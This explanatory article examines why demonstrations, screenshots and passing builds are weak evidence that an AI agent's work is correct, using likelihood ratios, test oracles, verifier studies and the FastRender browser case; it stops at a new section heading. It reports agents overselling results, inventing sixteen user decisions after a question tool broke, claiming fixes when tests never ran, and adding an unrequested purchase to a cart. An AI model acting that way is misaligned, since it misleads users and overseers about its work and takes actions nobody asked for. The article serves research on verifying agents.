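# Why demonstrations, screenshots and passing builds are weak evidence that an AI agent's work is correct, and what stronger verification looks like

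## What counts as evidence that an agent's work is correct

An AI agent is an AI model that carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as a code editor, a terminal or a web browser. People give agents work they used to give a colleague, such as fixing a bug, adding a page or bringing accounts up to date. The agent works alone and returns a result, and someone then has to decide whether to accept it.

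That decision often rests on signs of success that come with the work, such as a demonstration, a screenshot, passing tests or an approving note. These signs are surface evidence, meaning that a person can see them without testing the claim they are supposed to support. They have some value, but how much depends on how often wrong work comes with the same signs, which is easy to overlook when all the signs are positive.

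### How an agent hands over its work

Much of the research concerns software. A developer describes a problem to an agent. *Groundability, Not Scale Alone* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) describes how the agent then explores the repository (the project's store of code), edits files, runs some checks, and returns a patch (a proposed change to the code) with a confident summary. A patch submitted for review and merging into the project is called a pull request. An automatic process, the build, then compiles the code and usually runs its tests, and the build is green when every step passes. A person or another AI model may read the change and approve it. By this point the developer has a summary, a green build and perhaps an approving comment, but may not have run the program.

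Office work follows the same pattern with fewer safeguards. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an assistant to track February's spending and update a report on savings for a house. The agent replies "Done—report updated." There are 51 recorded events behind that reply. The saved report gives the Amazon total as $1,147, but the account data that the agent had retrieved gives $1,832.48. The agent had updated the report, as it said, but with the wrong number.

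### Three claims under one tick

People who accept work because its checks pass tend to assume that it does what somebody asked for, that it is secure and respects privacy, and that people want it and can maintain it. Each of these claims can be true while the others are false.

Suppose an agent adds a button to a shop's website that lets customers download their invoices. In the demonstration, someone clicks the button and an invoice appears. This is some evidence that the button does what the shop asked for, but it shows almost nothing about whether a customer can read a stranger's invoice by changing one digit in the web address. It also doesn't show whether the agent built a second invoice generator that somebody must now maintain, when the project already had one, or whether any customer wanted the button.

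Examining the code cannot settle whether people want the work. *Harden and Catch for Just-in-Time Assured LLM-Based Software Testing*, a 2025 paper on open problems in testing, points out that software engineering is partly a social process, so one engineer's or user's standard of correct behaviour may differ from another's. Two reasonable people can agree on everything a demonstration showed and still disagree about whether the change should be merged.

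### Oracles, specifications and two kinds of error

Every check needs something that decides whether an output is right, which testers call an oracle. It may be an expected value, a rule, a reference program or a person. The most obvious basis for an oracle is a specification, which states what the work must and must not do.

*LLM-Based Test Oracles* (Mughal and Bilal, 2026), a review of tests in which language models write or act as the oracle, uses leap years as an example throughout. Suppose someone asks an agent for a program that decides whether a given year is a leap year. Under the specification, a year is a leap year if it is divisible by 4, except that years divisible by 100 must also be divisible by 400. So 2024 and 2000 are leap years and 1900 is not.

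Suppose the agent forgets the exception and delivers a program that only tests for division by 4. The program still gives the right answer for every year from 1901 to 2099, so a user who tried it on the birth years of living relatives would find no errors and accept it. This is a false acceptance, in which a check passes wrong work. Suppose instead that the program is right, but the tester misremembers the rule, believes that a year ending in 00 is never a leap year, and marks the answer for 2000 as a mistake. This is a false rejection, in which a check fails correct work, here because the oracle is wrong.

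The survey on which later work builds, including Mughal and Bilal's, is *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, by Barr, Harman and colleagues (2015). To define the two errors exactly, Barr and colleagues imagine a perfect oracle G, the "ground truth", which always gives the right answer. For a real oracle D and any observed behaviour a:

- D is sound if D(a) implies G(a). Whatever it accepts is right, so it makes no false acceptances.
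- D is complete if G(a) implies D(a). Whatever is right, it accepts, so it makes no false rejections.

They add that an oracle cannot, in general, be both, and that nobody can know the ground truth except in the most trivial cases. It can be known for leap years, for example, but not for a redesigned checkout page. The difficulty of getting a reliable oracle is called the oracle problem. When specifications and automatic methods run out, the last source of answers is a person, who may know the informal expectations and norms that nobody wrote down.

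It also matters where an oracle gets its answers, which the test itself may not show. Suppose an agent's faulty program treats 1900 as a leap year. A tester who reads the calendar rule will write a test that expects "no". A tool that writes tests by running the program will expect "yes", so the faulty program will pass. Mughal and Bilal call the tool's oracle implementation-derived. It takes current behaviour as the standard, so it catches later changes but accepts any bug already present. Just over half of the 83 studies in their review reach a verdict with no specification at all. They rank sources by trustworthiness on conceptual grounds, without measured error rates, and concede that a defective specification can be a worse guide than a well-tested program. It is still useful to ask of any verdict, as they do, what someone could cite to defend it.

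### Asserted and attested evidence

Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) draw a related distinction between asserted and attested evidence in *VeriCUA*, a system for checking agents that operate phones and computers. Asserted evidence is what the agent says or records about its own work. Attested evidence is an observation of the resulting state of the system, made for example by reading a file or querying a database. If an agent's task was to edit a note, its action log shows that it attempted the edit, while opening the file afterwards shows whether the edit is there.

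In their system, asserted evidence can suggest where to look next, but it can never establish on its own that a requirement is met. The system marks each requirement as met, unmet or unknown. In one case, an agent had to record one video and reported success. Two other automatic judges passed the run, but the phone's media store held three new clips instead of one.

Attested evidence also has limits. A screenshot taken after an action is attested evidence only of what was on the screen, which may include edits that nobody has saved. A screenshot taken before the action is no better than a statement of intent. The evidence has to bear on the claim, and the verifier has to know what to look for. Sanayei and colleagues' comparison of verifiers supports both points. A judge that read only the agent's reply was far worse at spotting unmet requirements than their own verifier, but a rival verifier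 with access to the final state and the full record of actions was even worse than that judge.

The third verdict, "unknown", is needed because an agent that edits a program may also change code used to test it. *When Passing Checks Do Not Establish Completion* (Gao, 2026) describes such a case in Django, a web framework. An agent's edit put a name that Python could not resolve into a function that the test runner also calls at startup. The runner crashed before it reached either of the two requested tests, but the agent claimed a fix. Neither test ran, so it would be wrong to record them as passed or failed. When Gao used the original function during startup and then restored the agent's version, both tests ran and failed.

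Gao's case is a crude form of a wider problem. Evidence produced by the process under test is weaker than evidence from outside it, usually because the same mistake can affect both the work and the evidence, even when the agent isn't dishonest. Guo and colleagues give an example, also from Django. An agent had to make a database lookup reject any value other than true or false. It added a guard that rejected every value not in the pair (True, False), and it added a test of its own. But Python treats the number 1 as equal to True, so the guard let 1 through and the project's official test still failed. An agent that overlooks the number 1 when writing the guard is likely to overlook it when writing the test.

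Control over the records raises a similar worry. Brömme (2026), in *An Evidence Model for Agentic Processes*, argues that evidence is weaker when the agents doing the work, the logging and the audit all sit inside one domain of trust. A tamper-proof log, on this account, proves only that nobody has altered an entry since the agent wrote it, and the entry may have been false to begin with. The paper is a conceptual draft with no experiments, but auditors of human organisations would find its argument familiar.

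A check is independent to the extent that its design and result do not depend on the agent that did the work. A test by a different author who has read only the specification is more independent than one by a second copy of the same model working from the same ambiguous request.

### How far a passed check should move an estimate

All of this can be put in numbers. The useful quantity is the likelihood ratio of a check:

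likelihood ratio = (share of correct work that passes) ÷ (share of wrong work that passes)

Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, takes a simple form if one works in odds. A 60% chance of being correct is odds of 60 to 40, or 1.5. Then:

odds after a pass = odds before × likelihood ratio

To turn odds back into a probability, divide them by one plus themselves.

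Take a stream of deliveries of which 60% are correct. Suppose that 95% of the correct ones could produce a convincing demonstration, and that 60% of the wrong ones could too, because the fault lies somewhere the demonstration does not go. These percentages are illustrative. The likelihood ratio is 0.95 ÷ 0.60, or 1.58. The odds rise from 1.5 to about 2.4, and the probability from 60% to about 70%. Now take a check with a ratio of 10, one that 95% of correct work passes and only 9.5% of wrong work does. The odds rise to 15 and the probability to about 94%. The same sums per hundred deliveries, 60 correct and 40 wrong:

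| Result | Correct deliveries | Wrong deliveries | Chance that the work is correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes the demonstration | 57 | 24 | 70% |
| Fails the demonstration | 3 | 16 | 16% |
| Passes the stronger check | 57 | 3.8 | 94% |
| Fails the stronger check | 3 | 36.2 | 8% |

The demonstration raises the chance that the work is correct by ten percentage points, but three in ten accepted deliveries are still wrong, which is more than people tend to expect after watching something work. The two illustrative ratios are plausible. The results of Sun and colleagues imply ratios of roughly 2.4 to 4.5 for a model that judges by the final screenshot, and roughly 5 to 11 for their own verifier, which reads stored files and databases.

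The table also shows that this weak check is much more informative when it fails than when it passes. Passing the demonstration raises the estimate from 60% to 70%, while failing it lowers the estimate to 16%. Programmers know this asymmetry from the Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra, who wrote in *Structured programming*, a working document of August 1969, that testing can serve "to show the presence of bugs, but never to show their absence". His reason was that the number of possible inputs is too large for anyone to demonstrate correctness by sampling them.

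The faulty leap-year program is wrong for three years in any 400 consecutive years. Ten years picked at random will miss all three about 93% of the time, so ten passes give a likelihood ratio of only about 1.08 against this fault. One wrong answer for 1900, however, proves that the program is faulty. A deliberate test of 1900 is worth more than hundreds of random tests because whoever chose it was thinking about how the program might be wrong.

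Dijkstra's remark needs two qualifications. First, *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* points out that if a function has finitely many inputs, trying them all does show the absence of bugs. A calendar that only has to cover 1900 to 2100 has 201 inputs, which a computer can try instantly, though the tester needs 201 right answers to compare against. Second, a failure is decisive only if the check seldom fails correct work. One AI reviewer in Guo and colleagues' study, working from organised but unchecked notes, rejected 91% of defective patches and 86% of acceptable ones, so its rejection should lower a 60% estimate that a patch is acceptable to about 59%.

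A likelihood ratio multiplies the prior odds that the work is correct. Of the 154 runs by the model GPT-5.4 that Guo and colleagues examined, the official tests marked 101 as defective, which leaves 34% acceptable. From that starting point, the illustrative demonstration raises the estimate to 45%, so a delivery with a convincing demonstration is still more likely wrong than right. The 34% figure comes from one model on one set of benchmark tasks and should not be applied to other projects. Larger programs are also harder to get entirely right. Dijkstra observed that if a program has N components and each is correct with probability p, the whole is correct with probability at most p to the power N. For a hundred components at 99% each, that limit is about 37%.

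Several pieces of weak evidence can add up to strong evidence if they are independent. Their likelihood ratios multiply, so five independent checks with a ratio of 1.58 would be worth about as much as one check with a ratio of 10. But an agent's summary, screenshot and demonstration usually come from the same run and rest on the same reading of the task. If wrong work that produces one of them nearly always produces the other two, the first has a ratio of 1.58 and the others multiply it by a ratio close to 1, which adds almost no evidence.

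Repeated attempts weaken the evidence further. If an agent may rework its output until the demonstration runs, and delivers only then, every delivery comes with a working demonstration whether or not the work is correct. The likelihood ratio for those deliveries is exactly 1, so the demonstration is no evidence of correctness. *Patch Correctness in Automated Program Repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports a controlled study, on 449 repair tasks, of models revising their code against tests they can see. Among Claude 3.7 Sonnet's first attempts that passed automatically generated tests, 50 of 229 failed an evaluation the model had not seen. For GPT-4o, 58 of 176 did. After rounds of revision against the generated tests, more patches passed them, but the number of those that failed the unseen evaluation rose to 64 of 251 for Claude and 71 of 198 for GPT-4o. Revision therefore produced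 a net increase of 8 correct and 14 wrong patches among those that passed the generated tests for Claude, and 9 and 13 for GPT-4o. Both models are old now, and Wu and colleagues warn against extending the result to every kind of test-guided revision. A modest and fairly safe inference is that some checks, and their results, should be hidden from the agent until it has finished.

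## Agents' reports, demonstrations and screenshots

### The agent's own report

When an agent stops work, it usually says that it has succeeded. This message is the easiest evidence to get, but its value depends on how accurately agents describe what they have done. In 2026, Transluce, an AI research organisation, studied this in about 8,600 real sessions with coding agents. Some came from a public collection called SWE-chat and the rest from Transluce's own use of agents.

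The researchers searched for what they call overselling. An agent oversells, intentionally or not, when a reasonable user reading its messages would think the work better, more complete or more thoroughly checked than the session record supports. An agent that reports passing tests without having run any has oversold its work, even if the tests would have passed. A caveat excuses the agent only if it names the actual gap, so a general invitation to report problems is not enough if the agent didn't run the tests.

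A language model, Claude Opus 5, labelled the sessions. For each one, it listed the agent's claims about the state of the work and looked for command output that could support them. It then marked the claims that the output contradicted, and any checks the agent claimed to have made but hadn't. It labelled a case severe if the conduct was flagrant or the consequences were serious. A second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, argued the agent's side in the severe cases and could overturn the label. 1.8% of the SWE-chat sessions contained a severe case.

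In one severe case, a user started a planning routine that was supposed to interview them and record their decisions for other agents to follow. The tool for asking questions was broken and returned an empty answer sixteen times. Each time, the agent made up a specific choice and attributed it to the user. It saved these decisions to a file and presented a summary to the user, who had never seen a question and asked where the answers had come from.

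The 1.8% figure is the share of sessions with a severe case, not the share of success reports that are false. It excludes milder cases, such as an agent that listed a new menu link under "Verified working" when the page was behind a login the agent could not pass. It probably also misses many omissions, which the researchers found harder to detect than false statements. The labels come from models, and each agent model in the data had worked on a different, non-random set of sessions, so the results are not a basis for ranking models. They also don't provide a likelihood ratio, because nobody counted how often wrong work came with a report of success.

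Smaller misstatements seem to be much more common, at least when agents browse the web. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) used an automatic verifier to classify the errors in web agents' runs on three benchmarks. The verifier recorded between 0.40 and 0.50 claims per run that the evidence contradicted or did not support for GPT-5, and between 0.82 and 1.08 for Fara-7B, a small model. One agent reported that a captioning model improved on earlier results by 6.2% on a standard measure, but the research abstract the agent had opened gave 2.8%. A user would have to open the abstract to notice the error. These counts also come from a model, and a single run can contain several such errors, but they suggest that the details in an agent's closing message deserve little weight.

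### What a demonstration samples

A demonstration is better evidence than a report because it shows that something ran. But it follows one path through the program, on inputs that somebody chose, at one moment. For the shop's invoice button, the path is to log in, click and download. The input is probably a customer with one ordinary invoice, so the demonstration doesn't cover a customer with no invoices or one whose order the shop partly refunded. A recording made on the day of delivery also won't show whether the button stops working once the shop has ten thousand invoices.

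A published recording may also leave out failed attempts. Suppose a feature works one time in five, and someone records ten attempts and publishes the best. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one good recording is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. The viewer couldn't distinguish that recording from one of a feature that nearly always works. Asking how many attempts there were therefore helps, and choosing the inputs oneself is better still.

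*Agentic Reward Modeling* (Cui, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which an agent tries a task several times and a second agent verifies each attempt, giving a verdict and a level of confidence. The user receives the attempt judged successful with the highest confidence. Choosing among several attempts can give the user a better result, but the chosen attempt is a poor guide to how the agent will do next time.

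### FastRender, a browser built by agents

A web browser that a large group of agents wrote in January 2026 shows how much a demonstration can leave unproven. On 14 January the coding company Cursor published a post about the project, later known as FastRender. Cursor wrote that the agents had run for close to a week and written over a million lines of code, aiming to build a browser from scratch (quoted by embedding-shapes (2026) in *Cursor's latest "browser experiment" implied success without evidence*). The post included a video of screenshots. In the caption, Cursor acknowledged that the result might look like "a simple screenshot" but stressed how hard the task was. Cursor's chief executive, Michael Truell, wrote on X that the browser "kind of works". His post had over 6 million views, according to Goldman (2026), in *Cursor used a swarm of AI agents powered by OpenAI*.

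Two days later embedding-shapes, a pseudonymous blogger, tried to compile the published code and got 34 errors. The project's recent automatic builds were failing, but Cursor had merged recent pull requests anyway. The blogger checked the last 100 commits (saved versions of the code) and found none that compiled cleanly. Cursor's post gave no build instructions and named no version that was known to work, though embedding-shapes conceded that the post never explicitly claimed the browser worked. The blogger proposed that if someone says they have built a browser, it should at least compile and display a trivial page.

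Within days the project met that minimum. Cursor added build instructions, and in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, the developer Simon Willison (2026) reports that he followed them on his own computer and got a working browser window. Google's home page looked mostly right, but its buttons had the wrong style and a huge plus sign appeared near one of them. His own site was legible, but a closing quotation mark appeared several times instead of once. He called the result very impressive.

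Wilson Lin, the engineer behind the project, answered the criticism in an interview published as *Wilson Lin on FastRender* (Willison, 2026). He said that the agents were allowed to introduce small errors because requiring every commit to compile would have held up thousands of others, and that later commits soon fixed the errors, so they did not accumulate. He also said that the browser was not intended for production use, and that the aim was to study how large numbers of agents work together.

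This explains much of what the blogger found. The project had nearly 30,000 commits, so the 100 that failed to compile were about 0.3% of them, and at the project's peak the agents were making thousands an hour. This sample didn't justify the blogger's suspicion that the browser had never compiled. The guess that the agents had never run the compiler was probably wrong, since Lin described compiler errors as part of the feedback that guided them. But Lin's explanation doesn't account for why Cursor announced the project without naming a version that outsiders could build. With thousands of commits to choose from, Cursor could have found one and published it alongside the video.

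The claim that the agents built the browser "from scratch" was also open to dispute. Willison thought the visible faults showed that the agents had not simply wrapped an existing browser engine, which would have drawn the pages properly. This is a reasonable inference, but it does not rule out borrowing smaller components. The code included Taffy, an existing library that handles two of the main methods for laying out a web page, and QuickJS, an existing engine for running JavaScript, the language that makes web pages interactive. Lin said an agent had brought in QuickJS as a stopgap while others worked on the project's own engine. He accepted that the agents should perhaps have written some of the borrowed parts themselves, and said his instructions had never specified how much they could borrow.

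At the time of the interview, the browser could not run JavaScript because one of the agents had put the feature behind a switch and left it off. GitHub, Wikipedia and CNN still loaded and were usable, though slow. Many websites need JavaScript to do anything beyond displaying text and pictures, and a screenshot of a loaded page doesn't show whether its menus and forms work.

Lin had chosen a browser partly because anyone can see how well it is working. Earlier in the project, the agents had also received screenshots of their output to compare with a reference image. Matching that image was therefore one of their goals, which is a reason to trust a screenshot less as evidence of anything it doesn't show.

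Truell's claim that the browser "kind of works" has mostly held up. Another Cursor engineer told Goldman that he would not delete Chrome for it. The build instructions were more useful than the video for judging the browser, because they let a stranger run it on pages he chose. His report of its faults was more informative than any picture of a page that looked right.

### What a screenshot leaves out

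A screenshot shows less than a demonstration because it captures only one moment. Cui and colleagues distinguish a computer's surface state, which is what the screen shows, from its hidden state, which includes files, settings and background programs. For some tasks, the decisive evidence is entirely in the hidden state, so even a careful person cannot judge the result from a screenshot.

Unsaved edits are the simplest case. An operation can also fail without a visible warning, so the screen looks the same as it would after a success.

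Partial work is harder to spot because the visible part is often correct. Sun and colleagues describe a shopping task that ended on a screen of cheap shoes. The page's underlying structure showed that it was a keyword search rather than the category page the task called for, and that it listed prices above the limit. In another run, the agent recommended a park in a convincing answer, but a map from 18 steps earlier showed a closer one. Two of three automatic judges passed that run, and examining the final screen more closely would not have exposed the error.

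An agent may also do something nobody asked for. Rosset and colleagues give the example of an agent that was asked to compare shipping options for a coolant sensor at two shops and also added the sensor to the cart. A screenshot of the comparison and the written answer would both look fine. Checklists have difficulty catching this sort of error, because a list based on the request covers what should happen and cannot cover everything else that might. Such errors seem fairly rare on the web tasks in their study, where the verifier recorded at most two unrequested side effects per hundred runs. However, that counts only the ones it detected, and one unwanted purchase may matter more than many small misstatements.

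Screenshots can also make correct work look wrong. Sun and colleagues describe a run in which an agent had to queue media in a particular order. The player's database held the right queue, but a judge working from the final screenshot failed the run.

### Judging a run from all its screenshots

One screenshot may be too few, but reviewing all of them is difficult because a long run can produce dozens, and the important detail may be visible for only a single step. A judge that sees only the last few screenshots will miss that detail if it appeared earlier, and a model that receives all of them at once may overlook it.

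The Universal Verifier, which Rosset and colleagues at Microsoft Research and the company Browserbase published in April 2026, sorts an agent's screenshots by what they could prove. A model first writes a rubric, a list of separate criteria with points attached, from the request alone. In earlier versions, a single step wrote and scored the rubric, and the model tended to invent criteria that the agent had already met. The verifier then rates every screenshot for its relevance to each criterion and examines the few most relevant ones. It scores the criteria once from the agent's text actions alone and once with the screenshots. If the two scores disagree, the screenshots take precedence, and the disagreement is a sign that the agent may have made something up. A separate pass checks for side effects that the user didn't request.

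The verifier reports two results. The process score measures how well the agent worked:

process score = points earned ÷ points available, counting only the criteria that apply

For example, one agent had to find the cost of a window seat on a direct flight. It earned 2 of 2 points for running the right search, 7 of 7 for establishing that direct flights existed, and 1 of 4 for reporting the cost, so its process score was 10 ÷ 13, or 0.77. If there had been no direct flights, the last criterion would have been left out of both the points earned and the points available. The outcome is a yes-or-no judgment of whether a reasonable user would consider the task done. An agent that does everything properly until it reaches a login page it has no password for can have a perfect process score and a failed outcome. The decision to accept the work should depend on the outcome.

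The team compared the verifier with two older judges, WebVoyager and WebJudge, on an in-house set of 140 human-labelled runs and a set of 106 runs labelled by outside human annotators.

| Judge and model | Failed runs passed, in-house set | Failed runs passed, outside set | Successful runs passed, outside set | Likelihood ratio, outside set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager, GPT-4o | 45% | 60% | 88% | 1.5 |
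| WebVoyager, GPT-5.2 | 10% | 28% | 82% | 2.9 |
| WebJudge, o4-mini | 22% | 40% | 88% | 2.2 |
| WebJudge, GPT-5.2 | 7% | 26% | 71% | 2.7 |
| Universal Verifier, GPT-5.2 | 1% | 8% | 69% | 8.6 |

In the paper's main comparison, WebVoyager accepts at least 45% of failed runs and WebJudge at least 22%, while the new verifier accepts 1% to 8%. The gap is partly due to the older models the older judges ran on. When all three use GPT-5.2, the older judges accept 7% to 28% of failed runs, so the gap is smaller but still large on the outside set. The new verifier also rejects nearly a third of successful runs.

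The 8% is a better guide than the 1%, because the team had refined its verifier against the in-house set. The 8% still needs some care, because the table uses the outside annotators' later judgements, which they could revise after seeing the verifier's verdict and reasons. Under their first judgements, which they made on their own, the verifier passed 5% of failed runs but only 38% of successful ones. The likelihood ratio is then 7.6, not much lower than under the later judgements, but the verifier rejects a far larger share of successful runs.

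Which set of labels is right depends on why the annotators changed their minds. They changed 34 judgements of outcome, 31 of them from success to failure. Some annotators may have deferred to the verifier's confident verdicts, but in at least some cases the verifier had found a real mistake. One agent had to find the cheapest certified used Porsche 911 that met several conditions. It set all the filters correctly but picked a car when a cheaper one was visible in the results. An annotator who had initially passed that run later wrote that they had given "too much credit for workflows that looked mostly correct". Apparently, people who watch a recording of an agent working methodically are as easily swayed by surface evidence as a model is.

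Similar results come from AgentRewardBench, a 2025 collection of 1,302 web-agent runs labelled by experts. According to Rosset and colleagues, no model judge tested on it had a precision above 70%, so at least three in ten of the runs that any judge accepted were failures. They also reviewed 30 runs that the experts had labelled successful and, by their own standard, judged 8 to be failures. Lenient judging can make agents look much more capable than they are. GPT-5's success rate on the WebVoyager benchmark was 90.6% according to the benchmark's own judge and 71.0% according to the Universal Verifier.

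### Reading the end state

A verifier can't find what no screenshot recorded, however well it sorts them. The alternative is to inspect the computer itself after the agent has finished, which can be much easier than the original task. Buying a book online takes many steps, but checking the purchase may only require a look at the order page. Cui and colleagues tested this by having Claude Sonnet 4.5 do both jobs. It completed 55.9% of a set of desktop tasks and had a success rate of 83.1% as a verifier.

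VeriCUA, the October 2026 system from Sun and colleagues, works in four steps. Suppose the request was to save a note with certain text.

1. The verifier looks around the machine to learn which apps, folders and databases exist, and where this particular app keeps its notes.
2. It turns the request into requirements, here that a new note exists and that it contains the text. The folder is only a place to look and never becomes a requirement, since the agent may have saved the note somewhere else that is equally valid. Counts are exact, so "a note" means one new note.
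3. It checks each requirement, by two different routes if it can, such as reading the file and querying the app's database. It can only read, so checking does not alter the evidence.
4. It applies fixed rules to the findings. One reading of stored data is enough to mark a requirement as met, but marking it unmet takes two separate findings that agree, because a single failed search may only mean that the verifier looked in the wrong place. If every mandatory requirement is met, the run passes. If any is unmet, it fails. Otherwise the verifier abstains.

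Sun and colleagues tested this on phone tasks (AndroidWorld), desktop tasks (OSWorld) and scientific software (ScienceBoard). They compared it with a judge that saw only the request and the final screenshot, and with a program that a model wrote for each task to inspect the machine. All three methods used the same model, Gemini 3 Flash. Abstentions count as failures in the two columns of passes.

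| Environment | Judge | Successful runs passed | Failed runs passed | Likelihood ratio | Runs decided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AndroidWorld | Final screenshot | 69.7% | 15.4% | 4.5 | 100% |
| AndroidWorld | Generated program | 84.8% | 16.9% | 5.0 | 100% |
| AndroidWorld | VeriCUA | 87.9% | 7.7% | 11.4 | 82% |
| OSWorld | Final screenshot | 75.0% | 27.9% | 2.7 | 100% |
| OSWorld | Generated program | 78.1% | 25.9% | 3.0 | 100% |
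| OSWorld | VeriCUA | 71.3% | 13.9% | 5.1 | 78% |
| ScienceBoard | Final screenshot | 60.0% | 24.8% | 2.4 | 100% |
| ScienceBoard | Generated program | 72.5% | 21.7% | 3.3 | 100% |
| ScienceBoard | VeriCUA | 60.0% | 5.4% | 11.1 | 70% |

On OSWorld, VeriCUA has half the screenshot judge's false acceptance rate but passes slightly fewer successful runs. These results make it look stricter than it is, because it declined to decide on about a fifth of the runs. The agent succeeded in 44.3% of the 361 runs, and readers can estimate the count for each verdict from this and the other published percentages.

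| VeriCUA's verdict on OSWorld | Successful runs | Failed runs | Share successful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | 114 | 28 | 80% |
| Abstain | 42 | 37 | 53% |
| Fail | 4 | 136 | 3% |

VeriCUA abstained on nearly all the successful runs that it did not pass. When it failed a run, it was right about 97% of the time. The runs it abstained on were split almost evenly between successes and failures, so an abstention is little evidence of whether a run succeeded, but the abstentions do identify 79 runs for a person to check. The screenshot judge failed 185 runs, 40 of which were successful, and gave no indication of which ones they were.

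The generated programs show that access to the machine is not enough. They could read the same files and databases, but the model wrote them without first checking where the data was, and they often queried the wrong place, particularly on scientific software. On OSWorld, they accepted almost as many failed runs as the screenshot judge did.

Sun and colleagues also ran VeriCUA on AndroidWorld with and without the ability to read stored data. Using only what the screen could show, it decided 45% of runs and accepted 57.6% of the successful ones. With stored data, it decided 82% and accepted 87.9%. In both cases it wrongly accepted three of 41 failed runs. Access to stored data let the verifier decide many runs on which it would otherwise have abstained, but did not reduce false acceptances here, presumably because its rules already required it to abstain when the screen was inconclusive. With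 only three false acceptances in each condition, though, the comparison could easily have missed a moderate difference in the false acceptance rate.

A stronger model does not replace this evidence. Switching the screenshot judge to a more capable model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, raised its accuracy on AndroidWorld only from 78.4% to 79.7%, while VeriCUA reached 90.5% with the weaker model. But when both judges could see only recordings, on a set of 1,019 runs, a simple judge using Claude Opus 4.8 reached 89.7% and VeriCUA on Gemini 3 Flash reached 87.2%. They scored about the same on the 284 hardest of those runs. An elaborate verifier's advantage therefore seems to come mostly from the evidence it can gather.

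That evidence takes more time and more calls to collect. VeriCUA took about 97 seconds per run on a set of phone tasks, compared with 60 for the generated programs, and reportedly makes about ten times as many calls as a single-call judge. Cui and colleagues try to reduce the work by having the verifier start with the final screenshot and a summary of the agent's actions, then look at earlier screenshots, and query the machine only if the screenshots don't settle the matter. But an unsaved document can look finished in the final screenshot, so the verifier may stop before it checks the file.

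VeriCUA can also miss some side effects. Its exact counts showed that the phone had recorded three videos when the user wanted one, and they would also show an extra entry in a list. But its instructions forbid adding requirements that the request does not imply, so that it doesn't fail good work over invented conditions. It would therefore probably miss a setting that the agent changed in an unrelated app, unless someone compared the whole machine before and after the task.

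Even a ratio of 5 offers limited protection when an agent can retry a task many times. Suppose an agent fails a task ten times. If each judge's errors were independent, the OSWorld screenshot judge would have about a 96% chance of passing at least one of those failures, and VeriCUA about a 78% chance. A judge's errors on the same task are probably correlated, so these figures are likely too high. But the number of attempts still matters to a user who sees only the one that passed.

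All of these rates depend on reference labels, which can be wrong. OSWorld's labels come from the benchmark's own checking programs, and Sun and colleagues report that about 18 of VeriCUA's 28 false acceptances there were runs that these programs had failed in error. If so, VeriCUA's true rate of false acceptance on OSWorld would be between 5% and 6%, rather than the 13.9% in the table. But correcting only VeriCUA's figure would be unfair, because some of the same runs may also count against the screenshot judge, and an audit that starts from one verifier's disagreements with the labels will tend to favour that verifier.

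In a separate audit of recorded runs, another model reviewed 81 cases in which VeriCUA contradicted the benchmark's label, without seeing either verdict. Its verdict matched VeriCUA's in 51 cases and the benchmark's in 20, and was uncertain in 10. Because these verdicts came from a model working from at most ten screenshots and a log of the agent's thoughts and actions, they are a reason for a person to re-examine the labels, but they don't prove the labels wrong.

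## Passing builds and test suites

A passing build is usually better evidence than a demonstration, because a demonstration follows one path through a program, while a build can run thousands of checks every time the code changes. How much better depends on which checks ran and what they tested.

### What each step of a build can detect

Builds vary between projects. A typical one compiles the code (translates it into a form the computer can run), applies style checks, runs the tests the project already had, and runs any tests that came with the change. For the shop's invoice button, the steps would work roughly like this:

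| Step | Faults it can detect | Faults it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Compiling | A missing bracket, or in many languages a misspelt name or a date where the code needs a number | Valid code that does the wrong thing |
| Style checks | Untidy layout, an unused variable, some patterns that often accompany bugs | A wrong total on the invoice |
| Old tests | Damage to login, checkout or anything else with a test | Any fault in the new button |
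| New tests | No invoice, or a wrong one, in the cases the tests cover | Cases nobody thought of, such as a partly refunded order |

An agent that changed nothing would pass the first three steps. Those steps can reveal some kinds of damage caused by a change, but only the new tests check whether the change does what the shop asked for.

Old tests are still valuable because other people wrote them before the agent started, so the agent's misreading of the request can't have influenced them. But they sometimes fail correct work. If the shop asks for prices to include tax, a test for the old price will fail, and someone has to update it. An agent with permission to edit old tests can do this itself, but it can also wrongly change a test that failed because of a real fault.

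The agent that wrote the code often writes the new tests too, so the tests can repeat its mistakes, as with the Django guard that let the number 1 through.

### Tests that fail before the fix and pass after it

A new test is no evidence of a fix if it would have passed without the fix. Suppose an agent corrects the faulty leap-year program and adds a test for 2024. The faulty program also gave the right answer for 2024, so the test would have passed before the correction. A test for 1900 fails on the old program, which shows that it can detect the fault, and passes on the new one.

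SWE-bench, a widely used benchmark for coding agents, relies on this idea. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains how it works. Each problem is based on a resolved bug report or request from one of 12 open-source Python projects and the code change that resolved it. Some tests fail on the original code and pass after that change. Others pass both before and after it, and check whether a patch breaks other parts of the code. The agent sees none of these tests, and its patch must pass all of them to solve the problem. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 problems that OpenAI selected in 2024 after three engineers reviewed each of 1,699 candidates.

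A test that fails before the official fix and passes after it can tell those two versions of the program apart, but it may also pass an agent's wrong patch. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined 17,861 training tasks with such tests in *Arctic-SWE*. They had a language model write plausible wrong patches and ran the real tests on them. On 5,351 tasks, or 30%, a wrong patch written from the problem description alone passed all the tests. A model also judged which patches were wrong, so the figure is approximate. Their explanation is that developers usually write such tests when they already have the fix, to stop an old bug from returning, and have no reason to think about other wrong fixes.

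The method also depends on the tests having run. An agent working on pytest, a tool for running Python tests, deleted the line that returned a function's result, which caused the same kind of startup crash as in Gao's Django case. None of the four tests Gao had chosen ran. When Gao restored only the missing line, the test for the requested fix failed and the other three passed, so the only safe verdict on all four before the repair was "unknown".

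Unlike a crash, a skipped test can go unnoticed. Gao also tested a helper script for running tests by deliberately removing npm, a program it depends on. The script could then report that all tests were clean without having run either of the two tests. A simple precaution is to have the build report how many tests ran and fail if the number is lower than expected.

### The Django flush case

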